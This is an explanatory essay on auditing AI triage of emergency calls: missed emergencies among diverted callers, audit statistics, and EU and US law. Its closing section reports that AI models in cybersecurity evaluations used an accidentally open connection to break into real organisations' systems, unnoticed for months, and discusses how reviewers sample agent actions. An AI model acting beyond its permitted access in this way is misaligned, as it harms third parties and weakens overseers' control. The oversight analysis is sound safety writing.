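A more careful service would leave the diverted calls out of the training data instead of counting them as non-emergencies. In the example this gives the correct risk of 10%, but only because the ambulances went out at random. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this approach can fail badly in other cases, even if the population never changes. In the paper's example, a model has outcome data for only a tenth of the population. Repeated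 retraining fits it more closely to that tenth, while its predictions for everyone else become as wrong as possible.

Their solution is to keep the rejected cases in the training data and prepare for the worst plausible outcomes in those cases. In a lending simulation, this did almost as well as knowing every outcome. Someone still has to decide what is plausible, which again requires the assumptions in the earlier table.

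Valdrighi and colleagues also allow for people changing their behaviour in response to the model. If callers discover that mentioning chest pain gets them an ambulance, more of them will mention it, and the software will then learn from calls it helped to shape.

### The same gap with human dispatchers

Defenders of these systems can rightly reply that human dispatchers leave the same gap. No AI was involved when Ruth's clinician advised her to rest, or when Hogan waited for her ambulance. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without the software. That is the fair comparison for a dispatch service too, because without AI it would still divert callers and lose track of many of them.

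Repeating one error across many calls isn't new either. A badly chosen question in NHS Pathways would affect every caller who reached it. But the questions and rules are written down, so a doctor reading them can notice that one is missing. The equivalent mistake is much harder to spot in a model with thousands of input variables, like the one in the Swedish trial.

Inconsistent human decisions harm patients, but they can also make missed emergencies easier to notice. Suppose 1,000 seriously ill people call with an unusual set of symptoms. If dispatchers divert half of them, crews meet the other 500, and somebody may notice the pattern. If software diverts all 1,000, no crew meets any of them. Calling back also helps less with software, which will normally give the same answers the same score, whereas a second dispatcher may decide differently. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges seem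 to respond to noise as if it were meaningful, which worsens their decisions but also gives researchers cases to compare.

Software can still be the better choice overall. If dispatchers miss 10% of every kind of emergency, they miss 1,000 out of 10,000. Software that misses only 500 would be a large improvement, even if all 500 were of the same kind. But those 500 would be harder to discover than the dispatchers' 1,000, and the same kind of patient would bear all the harm, year after year.

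Once someone discovers the error, it is easier to correct in software than in dispatchers. Developers can run a corrected version on all of last year's calls and list the callers it would have treated differently, and the service could then trace those callers. Every similar call from that day on would get the new ranking. Dispatchers can't forget what they know and take last year's calls again. Retraining them also takes much longer, and some will go back to old habits.

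## Ways to find errors among low-priority calls

Most ways of checking diverted calls supply missing information about what happened to the patients. Only expert judgement and randomisation address what would have happened if the calls had not been diverted, and neither can establish this for an individual patient.

### Linking calls to hospital and death records

Record linkage can cover every caller fairly cheaply, because hospitals and death registers already hold the outcomes. In *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) linked hospital records to 98,946 calls made to England's NHS 111 line. Staff without clinical training had triaged these callers first, and then a clinician, usually a nurse, triaged them again.

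The researchers looked for callers whom the clinician had judged able to wait more than six hours. They counted a case as potential undertriage if, within 24 hours, a hospital admitted the caller or an emergency department placed them in one of its two most urgent categories. This happened in 1,725 calls, or 1.7%.

Many cases of potential undertriage may not have been errors. A caller can get worse after a sound decision, or go to hospital for something else. Of the potentially undertriaged patients admitted to hospital, 63% went home within a day, and some of those had come in for planned treatment.

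Linkage is better at showing where to look for errors. The odds of this kind of undertriage were more than five times as high at one provider as at another, although both used the same software. The odds were 16 times as high for clinicians near the top of the range as for those near the bottom, after adjusting for callers' ages, symptoms and other factors.

The undertriage rate also depends heavily on the definition of undertriage. *Regional Virtual Acute Care Helpline in Singapore* reports a rate of 4.9% (110 of 2,232 calls), based on hospital visits within 72 hours. The longer period alone could explain much of the difference from England. A service should therefore choose its definition before seeing any results, and compare its rate mainly with its own earlier figures.

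Linkage fails when the service doesn't know who the patient is. In the two Swedish regions that Spangler and colleagues studied, 30% of the callers whom nurses referred to non-emergency care had no valid identity number on record, compared with 9% of all callers. Often somebody else had made the call, the patient was confused or drowsy, or the nurse had forgotten to ask. Confused patients are more likely than most to be seriously ill, so the untraced callers may not resemble the rest.

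With good identifiers, researchers can follow even people who were never triaged. Nearly 18% of the 20.6 million calls to NHS 111 each year end before the caller speaks to anyone. In *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call*, Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson (2026) used routine data from the Bradford area to study how soon such callers reached an emergency department.

The main drawback of linkage is the loss of privacy. An emergency call can reveal an overdose or a violent partner, and people who expect such details to be shared may hesitate to call. Sexton's team worked with coded data. NHS England matched the records by NHS number and date of birth, then removed the identifying details. Such data is enough for counting cases, but reviewers need to know who the patient is to phone them or find the recording of their call. A reasonable compromise is for a separate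 body to link every call, return totals, and identify only the patients whose cases clinicians need to review.

### Searching for warning signs

Reading the hospital file of every diverted caller would take too long. A trigger tool searches the records for warning signs, such as a repeat call or a hospital admission, and passes only the cases that have one to reviewers.

Spangler and colleagues followed up 1,089 adults whom Swedish dispatch nurses had referred to non-emergency care over four months. Within a week, 258 of them (24%) had visited an emergency department, and hospitals had admitted 99. Two senior nurses read the records of these visits and flagged 32 cases of possible harm. They and the dispatch centres' medical directors discussed these cases and 48 others that were hard to classify, listened to the recorded calls, and found six avoidable harms.

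None of the six cases of harm was a death. One patient with an inflamed bowel got antibiotics late, which may have contributed to permanent harm, and several elderly patients waited too long for pain relief. All six patients were among the 99 admitted to hospital. Five reached the emergency department within 72 hours, and the sixth took 73. The researchers therefore suggest reviewing only admissions within three days of the call, which would find most of the harm and leave less than a tenth of the files to review. This rule would also have found Ruth, the invented caller with the aching back, because she reached hospital two days after her call.

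Six is a minimum, since the researchers had to exclude 787 of the 1,876 callers, most often because the caller had no valid identity number. A search for admissions also misses anyone who dies at home, so deaths need to be a separate trigger.

The definition of avoidable harm causes a further problem when the tool is used to check AI. Reviewers counted a case only if the nurse had failed to interview the patient adequately, judged against clinical guidelines. In all six cases, the centres' rule-based software would have sent an ambulance if the nurses had followed it strictly. This is not strong support for the software, because a nurse who followed the guidelines could hardly have committed an error under this definition, which makes such a result likely. If an AI system missed a pattern of illness that the guidelines also omit, reviewers using this definition would find nothing wrong. They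 should therefore also record cases in which a seriously ill patient got no ambulance although everyone followed the rules.

### Auditing a random sample

A random audit can show how many errors a trigger tool missed, which the tool itself can't do. The invented service from the previous section sends ambulances to 60,000 callers a year, of whom 12,000 are seriously ill, and diverts another 40,000. Suppose it checks what happened to 1,000 randomly chosen diverted callers and finds that ten were seriously ill.

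Ten in 1,000 is 1%, so about 400 of the 40,000 were probably seriously ill (95% interval roughly 190 to 730). The service therefore sent ambulances to about 12,000 of 12,400 serious emergencies, or 97%, with an interval from 94% to 98%. Based on its records before the audit, that share could have been anywhere from 23% to 100%. Narrowing the range this much takes about three audits a day.

Auditors can ring callers the next day, but the caller is often not the patient. In *Health care pathways described by care-seekers*, a Swedish study of 156 emergencies, patients made only 8% of the calls. Relatives, partners and others close to them made 66%, and bystanders, who may not know how the patient fared, made 14%.

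Patients who have died or are in hospital are also unlikely to answer. If auditors reach 800 of the 1,000 callers and find ten serious cases, the true number in the sample could be from 10 to 210. The auditors would need to look up the other 200 in hospital and death records.

Auditors should find out what happened to the patient rather than just triage the call again. In the English study, the clinicians who triaged calls a second time raised fewer false alarms than the non-clinical staff but missed more sick patients. Among callers admitted to hospital within a day, the non-clinical staff had recommended care within six hours for 94.1%, and the clinicians for 81.5%. An audit that treated the clinicians as correct would have counted some of the non-clinical staff's good decisions as mistakes.

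An auditor's false alarms can also badly inflate the estimate, because serious cases are so rare. An auditor who wrongly classes 1% of harmless calls as serious would report about ten serious cases in 1,000 calls even if there were none.

A crew visit would give a firmer answer because the crew could take vital signs, but it would use some of the ambulance time that diversion is meant to save. A prompt visit or call might also rescue a patient, which is a good reason to make one, but the audit would then not show how the patient would have fared without it.

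### Auditing doubtful calls more often

The service can learn more from the same 1,000 audits by auditing doubtful calls at a higher rate. Suppose it classes 4,000 of the diverted calls as doubtful, and audits one in 10 of those and one in 60 of the others. To estimate the total number of serious cases, it counts each one found among the doubtful calls as 10 and each one found among the others as 60.

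| | Diverted calls | Audited | Serious cases found | Each case represents | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 4,000 | 400 | 28 | 10 | 280 |
| Others | 36,000 | 600 | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| All | 40,000 | 1,000 | 30 | – | 400 |

The estimate is still 400, but the service has found 30 seriously ill patients instead of ten, and the margin of error is about a fifth smaller. Without the weights, the service would wrongly estimate 1,200 missed emergencies from 30 cases in 1,000.

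Reviewers can start with calls about vague complaints. The Danish study *Which symptoms pose the highest risk in patients calling for an ambulance?* found that 3.2% of patients whose calls dispatchers coded as "unclear problem" died the same day or the next, compared with 0.7% of those with chest pain. Many of these patients got ambulances, so the figures don't show the risk among diverted callers. Reviewers can also check very short calls. In Sexton and colleagues' data, calls under five minutes had 66% higher odds of a low ranking followed by a hospital admission than calls of 10 to 15 minutes.

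The service still has to audit some calls that seem clear, as Ruth's did. If the AI is confidently wrong about one kind of patient, its scores will put all of those patients in the "others" row, and a service that audits only doubtful calls will never find them.

### Why counting deaths is not enough

Deaths are the most important outcome but the hardest to use. If none of 3,000 diverted callers dies, the true death rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (three divided by 3,000, the same calculation as for the New Orleans recordings). That rate would mean 40 deaths a year in the invented service.

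Comparing two groups takes far more callers. Suppose 1 in 1,000 callers dies without AI, and the service wants to know whether AI raises this to 2 in 1,000. The number of callers needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates, 0.001 and 0.002. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. The answer is about 23,500 callers per group. Detecting a smaller rise, from 1 to 1.5 deaths per 1,000, would take about 78,000 per group.

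More common outcomes are easier to study. Detecting a rise in serious illness from 1% to 2% would require only about 2,300 callers per group. Services should therefore track intensive care admissions, other hospital admissions and repeat calls as well as deaths, even though an admission is less clearly a harm than a death.

### Asking experts what would have happened

An audit can show that a diverted caller was seriously ill, but not whether an ambulance would have helped. One way to judge that is to ask experts.

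In *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch*, Andersen, Johnsen and colleagues (2014) traced 94,488 Danish callers whose calls dispatchers had not ranked as highly urgent. On the day they called, 192 of them died. Of these deaths, 40 had records too poor to assess. Three experienced emergency doctors reviewed the other 152 using patient charts and recordings of the calls. They concluded that a more urgent response might have prevented 18 of the deaths, but that none was definitely preventable. In 13 of the 18 cases, the dispatcher had not used the protocol or had used it incorrectly.

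This is fairly reassuring about patients who wait somewhat longer for an ambulance. It reveals little about diversion, because only one of the 152 patients had the lowest ranking, for which the service sends no ambulance. Ruth would not have been included either, since she died several days after her call. The researchers could trace callers only if the dispatch system held a valid identity number and code, which it did for 191,524 of 314,134 calls.

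A panel can find that no death was definitely preventable even when a faster response would have saved some patients. If a faster response would have given each of the 18 patients a 20% chance of survival, it would have saved three or four of them. Panels should therefore estimate each patient's chance of survival as a number.

Research on intensive care gives some idea of how reliable such numbers are. After a cardiac arrest, doctors often withdraw life support from comatose patients whom they don't expect to recover, so nobody can learn whether those patients would have woken. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025), 38 experts spent 1,032 hours estimating the chance of recovery for 1,431 patients who had died after life support was withdrawn or from complications such as organ failure. In 686 cases (48%), the experts disagreed about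 whether the patient had had even a 1% chance.

The experts were at least consistent. When they rated 34 cases again a year or more later, most of their answers were the same or one step away on a seven-step scale. The researchers also included 30 patients who had in fact recovered, without telling the experts, and no expert put these patients' chances of recovery at 25% or less. But this shows only that experts recognise patients who do well. Nobody can check their estimates for the other patients, who the experts knew had died. The experts also gained their experience in a system where treatment often stops before anyone can learn whether the prognosis was right.

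*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* used these estimates to compare prediction models. Two models ranked patients with known outcomes almost equally well, scoring 0.882 and 0.884. For patients whose outcomes were unknown, one model's predictions differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points and the other's by five. A hospital that checked only how well the models ranked known cases would have missed this difference.

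The model that agreed more closely with the experts gave much less accurate probabilities for the known cases, and the experts themselves could be wrong, so its agreement with them doesn't make it the better model. A dispatch service should probably reserve panels for deaths and the most serious harms, but also include some patients who did well, with their outcomes hidden, to test the panel's judgement.

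### Running the AI silently

Before a service lets AI influence decisions, it can run the software on live calls and store the suggestions without showing them to dispatchers. Hospitals already test AI this way. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British system whose output was hidden from doctors during its evaluation, so it could not affect patients' care.

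Silent running is especially useful for a diversion tool because dispatchers still send ambulances to callers the AI would divert. Suppose that in three months the AI would have diverted 2,000 callers who got an ambulance, and crews found that 60 of them were seriously ill. The service would learn about those 60 potential errors without withholding an ambulance from any of those callers. It can no longer do this once dispatchers start following the tool.

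Silent running provides no outcomes for callers whom both the dispatcher and the AI would divert, so the service still needs audits. It also can't show how dispatchers will respond to the AI's suggestions. In Copenhagen, the software's advantage largely disappeared once dispatchers had to act on them. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes a similar point about laboratories, where silent running can test a program's accuracy and reliability but can't show how much work it will save.

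A review of silent trials found huge variation in methods and a lack of clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A service should decide before a trial how long to run it and how many serious errors to accept. Otherwise, it may keep running the software until the results look good.

### Randomising between equally urgent callers

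Randomisation can show how much getting an ambulance sooner helps on average. When two callers seem equally urgent and only one ambulance is free, the software could choose at random who gets it first, and the service could later check both callers' hospital and death records. Over thousands of such pairs, any difference in outcomes beyond chance would be due to the wait.

The trials in Copenhagen and Sweden randomised whether dispatchers saw the AI's advice, so they measured the effect of the advice, not the effect of sending an ambulance. Randomising whether an ambulance is sent would be more controversial but not technically difficult. *Video Streaming or Telephone Communication During Emergency Medical Services Dispatch Calls*, a Danish trial, has already combined randomisation in a dispatch centre with linked data on deaths, intensive care and time in hospital.

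The result would apply only to close decisions. Ruth would never have entered the draw, because the clinician thought she had a strained muscle and a stomach bug. To learn about callers like her, the service could send a crew to one in every 100 callers it would normally divert. The invented service would make 400 extra ambulance callouts a year, or about one a day. This would be too few to measure an effect on deaths, but the crews could record how ill the patients were.

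When only one ambulance is available and the dispatcher has no good reason to prefer either patient, drawing lots is defensible. It may seem callous, but somebody has to wait anyway. Dispatchers may have a worry that they can't put into words but that can be well founded, so they should be able to take a caller out of the draw before they see the result, and the service should record how often they do so. The draw should include only callers who rang at about the same time, because someone who has already waited much longer has a stronger claim.

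Withholding a promising AI tool from half of the callers raises the opposite concern. If the tool would prevent one death per 1,000 callers, about 24 people in a control group of 23,500 would die who could have been saved. But if the tool causes one extra death per 1,000, using it for 40,000 callers a year would cause 40 deaths a year, with no control group to reveal them. A trial is justified while nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, and an independent committee should be able to stop it early.

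Using medical AI without such a test is common. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration.

### A minimum plan for one call centre

A centre the size of the invented service would need a data agreement with hospitals and some reviewers. If an audit takes half an hour, 1,500 audits a year would take 750 hours, a little under half of one full-time job. The centre should begin with at least three months of silent running, during which it audits its dispatchers' own diversions to get a baseline. Once dispatchers can see the AI's suggestions, it should do the following:

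- Log the patient's identity number, the AI's score and suggestion, the software version, whether the dispatcher saw the suggestion, and what the dispatcher decided. Log the arrival time of every ambulance, including those that a nurse or contractor orders later.
- For the first year, hide the suggestions on a random half of eligible calls. Compare everyone in the two halves, including callers who got an ambulance, because the AI may change who is diverted.
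- Each year, audit 1,000 random calls that dispatchers diverted after the AI suggested it. Audit another 500 diverted calls, choosing doubtful ones more often.
- Each month, link all diverted callers to hospital and death records. Review every death within a week and every intensive care admission within three days, plus a random share of other admissions. (At the Swedish rate of 9% within a week, hospitals would admit about 3,600 of the 40,000 callers, too many to review in full.)
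- Every three months, publish the numbers of callers diverted, audited and untraced, the serious cases and deaths, and the waiting times for ambulances ordered after a diversion. Break these down by age and language where the numbers allow.

The centre should publish its stopping rules before it switches the suggestions on. Suppose the medical director decides, based on the baseline audit, that at most 1% of callers diverted on the AI's suggestion may turn out to be seriously ill. If the 1,000 random audits find 18 or more serious cases, the true rate is very probably above 1%, and the centre should switch the suggestions off. It can do so as soon as it finds the 18th case, without waiting for the end of the year.

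Three or fewer serious cases would be good evidence that the rate is below 1%, provided the auditors traced everyone. With 4 to 17 cases, the rate could be above or below 1%, so the centre should keep auditing and not extend the AI to other kinds of call.

If the AI even once suggests diverting a caller whose answers required an ambulance under the written protocol, the centre should switch off suggestions for that kind of call the same day. It should then use the log to find earlier callers who got the same suggestion and ring them.

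## What the law requires in the European Union and the United States

A call centre could adopt all of these checks voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is the law that comes closest to requiring them. It will make emergency services and their software suppliers monitor AI that ranks calls. But it doesn't explicitly require anyone to find out what happened to callers who got no ambulance, and most of the relevant duties don't begin until December 2027.

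### Which software counts as high-risk

Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists uses that qualify. Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, AI that dispatches police, firefighters or medical help or sets their priority, and AI that triages emergency patients.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this definition to particular products. One example is a program that transcribes a call as it happens, compares it with past calls and checks it for signs of a life-threatening emergency. This closely resembles the Copenhagen software, and the Commission considers it high-risk even though it only assists the call-taker. The Commission also lists software that assigns a level of urgency to 112 calls. The examples don't include a prompt like Seattle's, which suggests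 sending less help, but a prompt to divert a caller effectively assigns the call a level of urgency.

Human oversight doesn't change the classification, so Seattle's main defence, that dispatchers have the final say, would not exempt its software in the EU.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems, including those that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a later assessment. The provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) decides for itself whether the system qualifies. It must document its reasoning and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The Commission accepts sorting documents into fixed folders as a narrow procedural task, but not scoring or ranking them. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate their health. A tool that estimates how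 ill each patient is, like the one in the Swedish trial, is very unlikely to qualify.

The New Orleans software would be a harder case because it looks for duplicate reports of a crash, and the Act's preamble gives detecting duplicates as an example of a narrow procedural task. Regulators would probably still refuse the exemption, since the Commission wants them to interpret it narrowly. The exemption is meant for systems that don't materially influence a decision, and a caller who answers "yes" and hangs up never reaches a dispatcher.

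Two kinds of software could escape the rules even though they can hide an emergency. The Commission places tools that only transcribe calls outside point 5(d), even if they pick out keywords. A transcript that highlights "backache" and omits "sweating" could mislead a dispatcher as badly as a wrong score. (If the transcript feeds a ranking model, the Commission treats the two as one system.)

The other gap concerns non-emergency lines. The Act doesn't define an emergency call, and the Commission suggests looking to EU telecoms law, which refers to communications made to get emergency relief. A call from someone like Ruth, who doesn't realise she is having an emergency and rings a non-urgent number, may not fit that definition. A European equivalent of Snohomish County's Ava might therefore fall outside the rules, unless regulators treated it as a system for triaging emergency patients.

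### What the Act requires of providers and call centres

The Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer, the organisation using the system. Here that is the call centre.

| Article | Who | Duty | Weakness for diverted callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Identify foreseeable risks and reduce them to an acceptable level throughout the system's life | The provider judges what is acceptable |
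| 10 | Provider | Examine the training data for bias and relevant gaps | No set method for filling a gap |
| 12, 19, 26 | Both | Log the system's operation and keep the logs for at least six months | The logs need not contain the patient's outcome |
| 14, 26 | Both | Enable trained staff to understand, override and stop the system | Staff can't correct errors they never hear about |
| 15 | Provider | Declare the system's accuracy and limit feedback loops | The accuracy figure may cover only recorded outcomes |
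| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and suspend it if it may present a risk | No explicit duty to trace callers |
| 27 | Deployer | Before first use, assess which groups the system could harm and how | A forecast, not a check on results |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance | No right to hospital or death records |
| 73 | Provider | Report deaths and other serious incidents | Somebody has to connect the death to the AI |

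Only the duty in Article 73 depends on somebody identifying a victim. The other duties apply even if nobody knows of any harm, but most let the provider or the call centre decide what to measure.

Under Article 15, a provider could declare an accuracy figure based only on patients who got an ambulance. The article's rule on feedback loops applies only to systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. A provider that retrains its software once a year and releases the result as a new version could argue that the rule doesn't cover it. In the earlier invented example, yearly retraining was enough to make the software divert more and more emergencies.

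Article 26 is more promising because it can apply even when the call centre knows of no deaths. A call centre must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to people's health or safety. If a random audit found that 3% of the callers diverted on the AI's suggestion were seriously ill, that would arguably be reason enough, even if all of them survived. However, the article doesn't explicitly require an audit.

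Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a check on what happened to callers, because the provider must "actively and systematically" collect data on how its system performs, from call centres or other sources. But the Act gives a software company no right to see hospital or death records, and the call centre often doesn't have them either. A company might try to comply by counting complaints and measuring how often dispatchers follow its prompts, but neither would reveal many of the callers who were wrongly diverted.

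The Commission must publish guidance on these monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The template would have been binding, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, made it voluntary. The Commission could still use the template to recommend that providers of diversion tools arrange with call centres to trace a random sample of diverted callers.

The Omnibus also gives providers and deployers a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as health records, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias that could endanger people. A call centre could use it to check whether callers with strong accents fare worse after a diversion. The Omnibus doesn't require this check or allow the centre to pass those records to the software company.

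### A diverted caller who dies at home

Suppose Marek, a 66-year-old man who lives alone in an EU city, calls 112 on 1 March 2028 with nausea and an aching jaw. The triage software suggests referring him to a nurse, the dispatcher agrees, and the nurse advises him to rest. A neighbour finds him dead on 4 March. A doctor gives heart disease as the probable cause, and nobody orders a post-mortem.

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident, which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or certain other serious harms. The neighbour and the doctor know that Marek died, but probably not that he had called 112, and the register of deaths probably doesn't record the call either. The call centre may hear from the neighbour, but would probably log that call as a new case under a different phone number. The software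 company has the duty to report because it is the provider, but it is the least likely to hear about the death.

Marek's family might find the call on his phone, but they would also have to suspect that the AI played a part in his death. The EU AI Act requires call centres to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. This notice would help his family only if Marek had told someone about it before he died.

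If the provider did learn of the death, its duty to report would not depend on proof that the AI caused it. A provider must report once it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and for a death, a suspicion is enough. The Commission also considers an indirect link sufficient, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, which gives an incorrect medical analysis by an AI system as an example. The company therefore could not avoid reporting just because a dispatcher and a nurse also made decisions about Marek.

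The company would still need some reason to suspect that the AI influenced the decision and that an ambulance might have saved him. The log would show the prompt, but the dispatcher might have diverted him without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened if an ambulance had been sent, and the Act doesn't specify how likely a causal link has to be. In an earlier example, delay caused about 20% of the deaths among callers who waited too long. That should be enough for a report, since reporting an incident doesn't establish blame, but a company could plausibly disagree.

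The law firm Freshfields gives the deadline as 15 days after the provider becomes aware of a serious incident, or 10 days if somebody died. The Act also counts the deployer's awareness "where applicable". Suppose the call centre links its calls to the register of deaths on 20 April and finds that Marek died, and on 15 May a reviewer listens to his call and concludes that the prompt was probably wrong. A cautious company would count from 20 April and file by 30 April, since the Act allows an incomplete initial report. The company could instead argue that a death after a call isn't a serious incident until somebody suspects the AI, which would make the deadline 25 May. If the centre never links its records, the reporting period may never start.

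A careful call centre could therefore have more reportable deaths than a careless one, and look more dangerous. The monitoring duties in Articles 26 and 72 partly counteract this, because deliberately ignoring deaths could breach them. Better tracing would have to happen soon after the call, because the Act requires logs to be available for only six months unless other law says otherwise. By comparison, Pamela Hogan's estate settled its lawsuit about four years after her call.

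Complete records would not solve the problem either, because Article 73 concerns particular incidents. If AI raised the number of deaths among diverted callers from 100 to 120, it would be unclear whether the company should report all 120 or none. Articles 9 and 26 deal with this better, because they concern risk and don't depend on explaining an individual death.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that should reveal harmful patterns. Reporting may work well for failures that people notice, such as software that crashes during a call, but an audit would usually have to find a pattern of wrong diversions before anyone could report it.

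### When the duties begin

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The requirements now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk because it is a regulated product or part of one. Dispatch software that legally counts as a medical device and needs outside certification may come under the later date. Deaths would then be reported mainly under medical device law's own rules.

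The postponement formally covers Articles 6 to 27, but not the articles on monitoring and incident reports, which have applied since August 2026. However, Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk, and it doesn't apply until December 2027. In practice, the reporting duty therefore applies to little in a call centre before that date.

Systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and a provider that has sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model. Older systems intended only for private companies have no final deadline, but if a system is intended for public authorities, the provider and the call centre must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design stays the same. Copenhagen's software, in regular use since autumn 2020, could therefore run for almost ten years before these duties apply. If the provider extended it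 from flagging cardiac arrests to suggesting diversions, the change of purpose would probably bring the duties forward.

### Scattered rules in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. States, counties and cities run 911 centres, and the White House's 2025 rules on high-impact AI bind only federal agencies.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain decision-support tools, but only if they advise a health professional who can independently review the basis for the advice. A prompt that gives no reasons to a dispatcher without a clinical licence doesn't seem to meet those conditions. But the FDA's policy is generally not to enforce device rules against questionnaires that recommend a suitable type of health care facility. A diversion tool does something similar, so its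 legal status is uncertain.

If such a tool is a device, its manufacturer must report a death within 30 days of learning that the device may have caused or contributed to it. This rule has the same weakness as the European one, since the manufacturer may not hear about the death. FDA rules also require ambulance providers to report deaths linked to devices they use, but the rules don't mention 911 centres.

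State laws on emergency dispatch typically deal with training, protocols and medical supervision. In 2024, Colorado passed a broader AI law covering important decisions, such as those about health care and essential government services, but postponed it the following year. As passed, the law targeted discrimination, so software that missed the same proportion of emergencies in every group could have complied.

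Professional standards come closer to an audit. The two main American associations for 911 staff, APCO and NENA, published a joint standard on quality assurance in 2015. It recommends that centres review at least 2% of their calls, along with those involving catastrophic loss or very ill patients. If the invented service applied that rate to its 40,000 diverted calls, it would review 800 a year, nearly as many as the random audit proposed earlier. But these reviews assess how staff handled the call, so a dispatcher who followed every rule but diverted a dying patient could get a perfect score. The standard is also voluntary unless a state or a contract makes it binding.

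None of these rules requires a 911 centre to find out what happened to callers it ranked as low priority, and privacy law can make this harder. Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy rules, a hospital can share records with another health care organisation for quality checks if both have a relationship with the patient. Many 911 centres don't count as health care organisations under HIPAA and would need another legal basis for getting the records. They can still require some tracking in their contracts. For example, Seattle could have required AMR to report the arrival time of every ambulance its nurses ordered.

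### Whether heavier duties would delay useful tools

The main argument against stricter rules is that callers can also die while a useful tool waits for approval. The Omnibus was partly a response to such concerns. According to its preamble, late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Small companies may find compliance costs hardest to bear, and the Omnibus lets them submit simpler documentation.

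The Copenhagen trial allows a rough estimate of the harm from delaying such software. At best, the alerts would have helped dispatchers recognise about 40 more cardiac arrests a year. Few of those patients would have survived, so a year's delay might have led to a few more deaths, or to none, since the trial found no clear benefit.

The Act could also obstruct the trials that would settle such questions. Article 60 lets a provider test a high-risk system on real cases before selling it, but participants generally have to give informed consent first. The only exception is for law enforcement. Someone calling about chest pain can't reasonably be expected to read a consent form. The Act's exemption for scientific research might cover a university trial like the Swedish one, which enrolled patients without asking first, but a company testing its own product could have difficulty relying on it.

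These are good reasons to make the rules more selective. The Act puts an alert that can only speed up an ambulance in the same category as a prompt that can stop one from being sent. Legislators could reduce the paperwork for alerts and require services that use AI to divert callers to trace a random sample of those callers. Such audits would cost little for a service the size of the invented one.

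## Supervising advanced AI when mistakes go unrecorded

A dispatch centre that sends nobody to a caller usually doesn't learn whether that was a mistake. Companies that develop advanced AI have the same difficulty with a much wider range of work. Their models write software, run experiments and operate computers for hours at a time, and people can check only a small part of this work. Supervisors mostly look at what seems suspicious, and some of the work is too hard for them to judge. In both dispatch and AI development, a low count of reported errors is weak evidence that few occurred.

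### An action that no reviewer opens

An AI agent is a model that acts on its own, for example by running commands on a computer. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions in a week. A filter flags 500 of them, and reviewers find that 50 were harmful. Nobody reviews the other 99,500, which could include no harmful actions or several thousand.

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discovered some serious errors of this kind months after they happened. It had been testing its models in exercises where they had to break into a fictional company's computers. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and some of them broke into the systems of real organisations.

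According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started looking for such incidents only after a competitor, OpenAI, disclosed a similar one on 21 July. It searched 141,006 past runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. Neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that this search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

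That last result is less reassuring than the size of the scan suggests. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the company already knew what these four looked like.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that, until then, the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. Six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, so a random sample of 1,000 had about a 4% chance of including one, and reviewers would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Random audits work well for estimating an error that affects 1% of diverted callers, but not for finding one that affects one run in 23,500. However, the company had a full transcript of every run and software that could read them all.

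### An answer that nobody can grade in time

Suppose a government asks an AI model whether a new pension rule will reduce poverty by 2060. The government will act on the forecast long before anyone can compare it with the result. Experts can judge whether the reasoning sounds sensible, but sensible reasoning can still lead to a wrong forecast.

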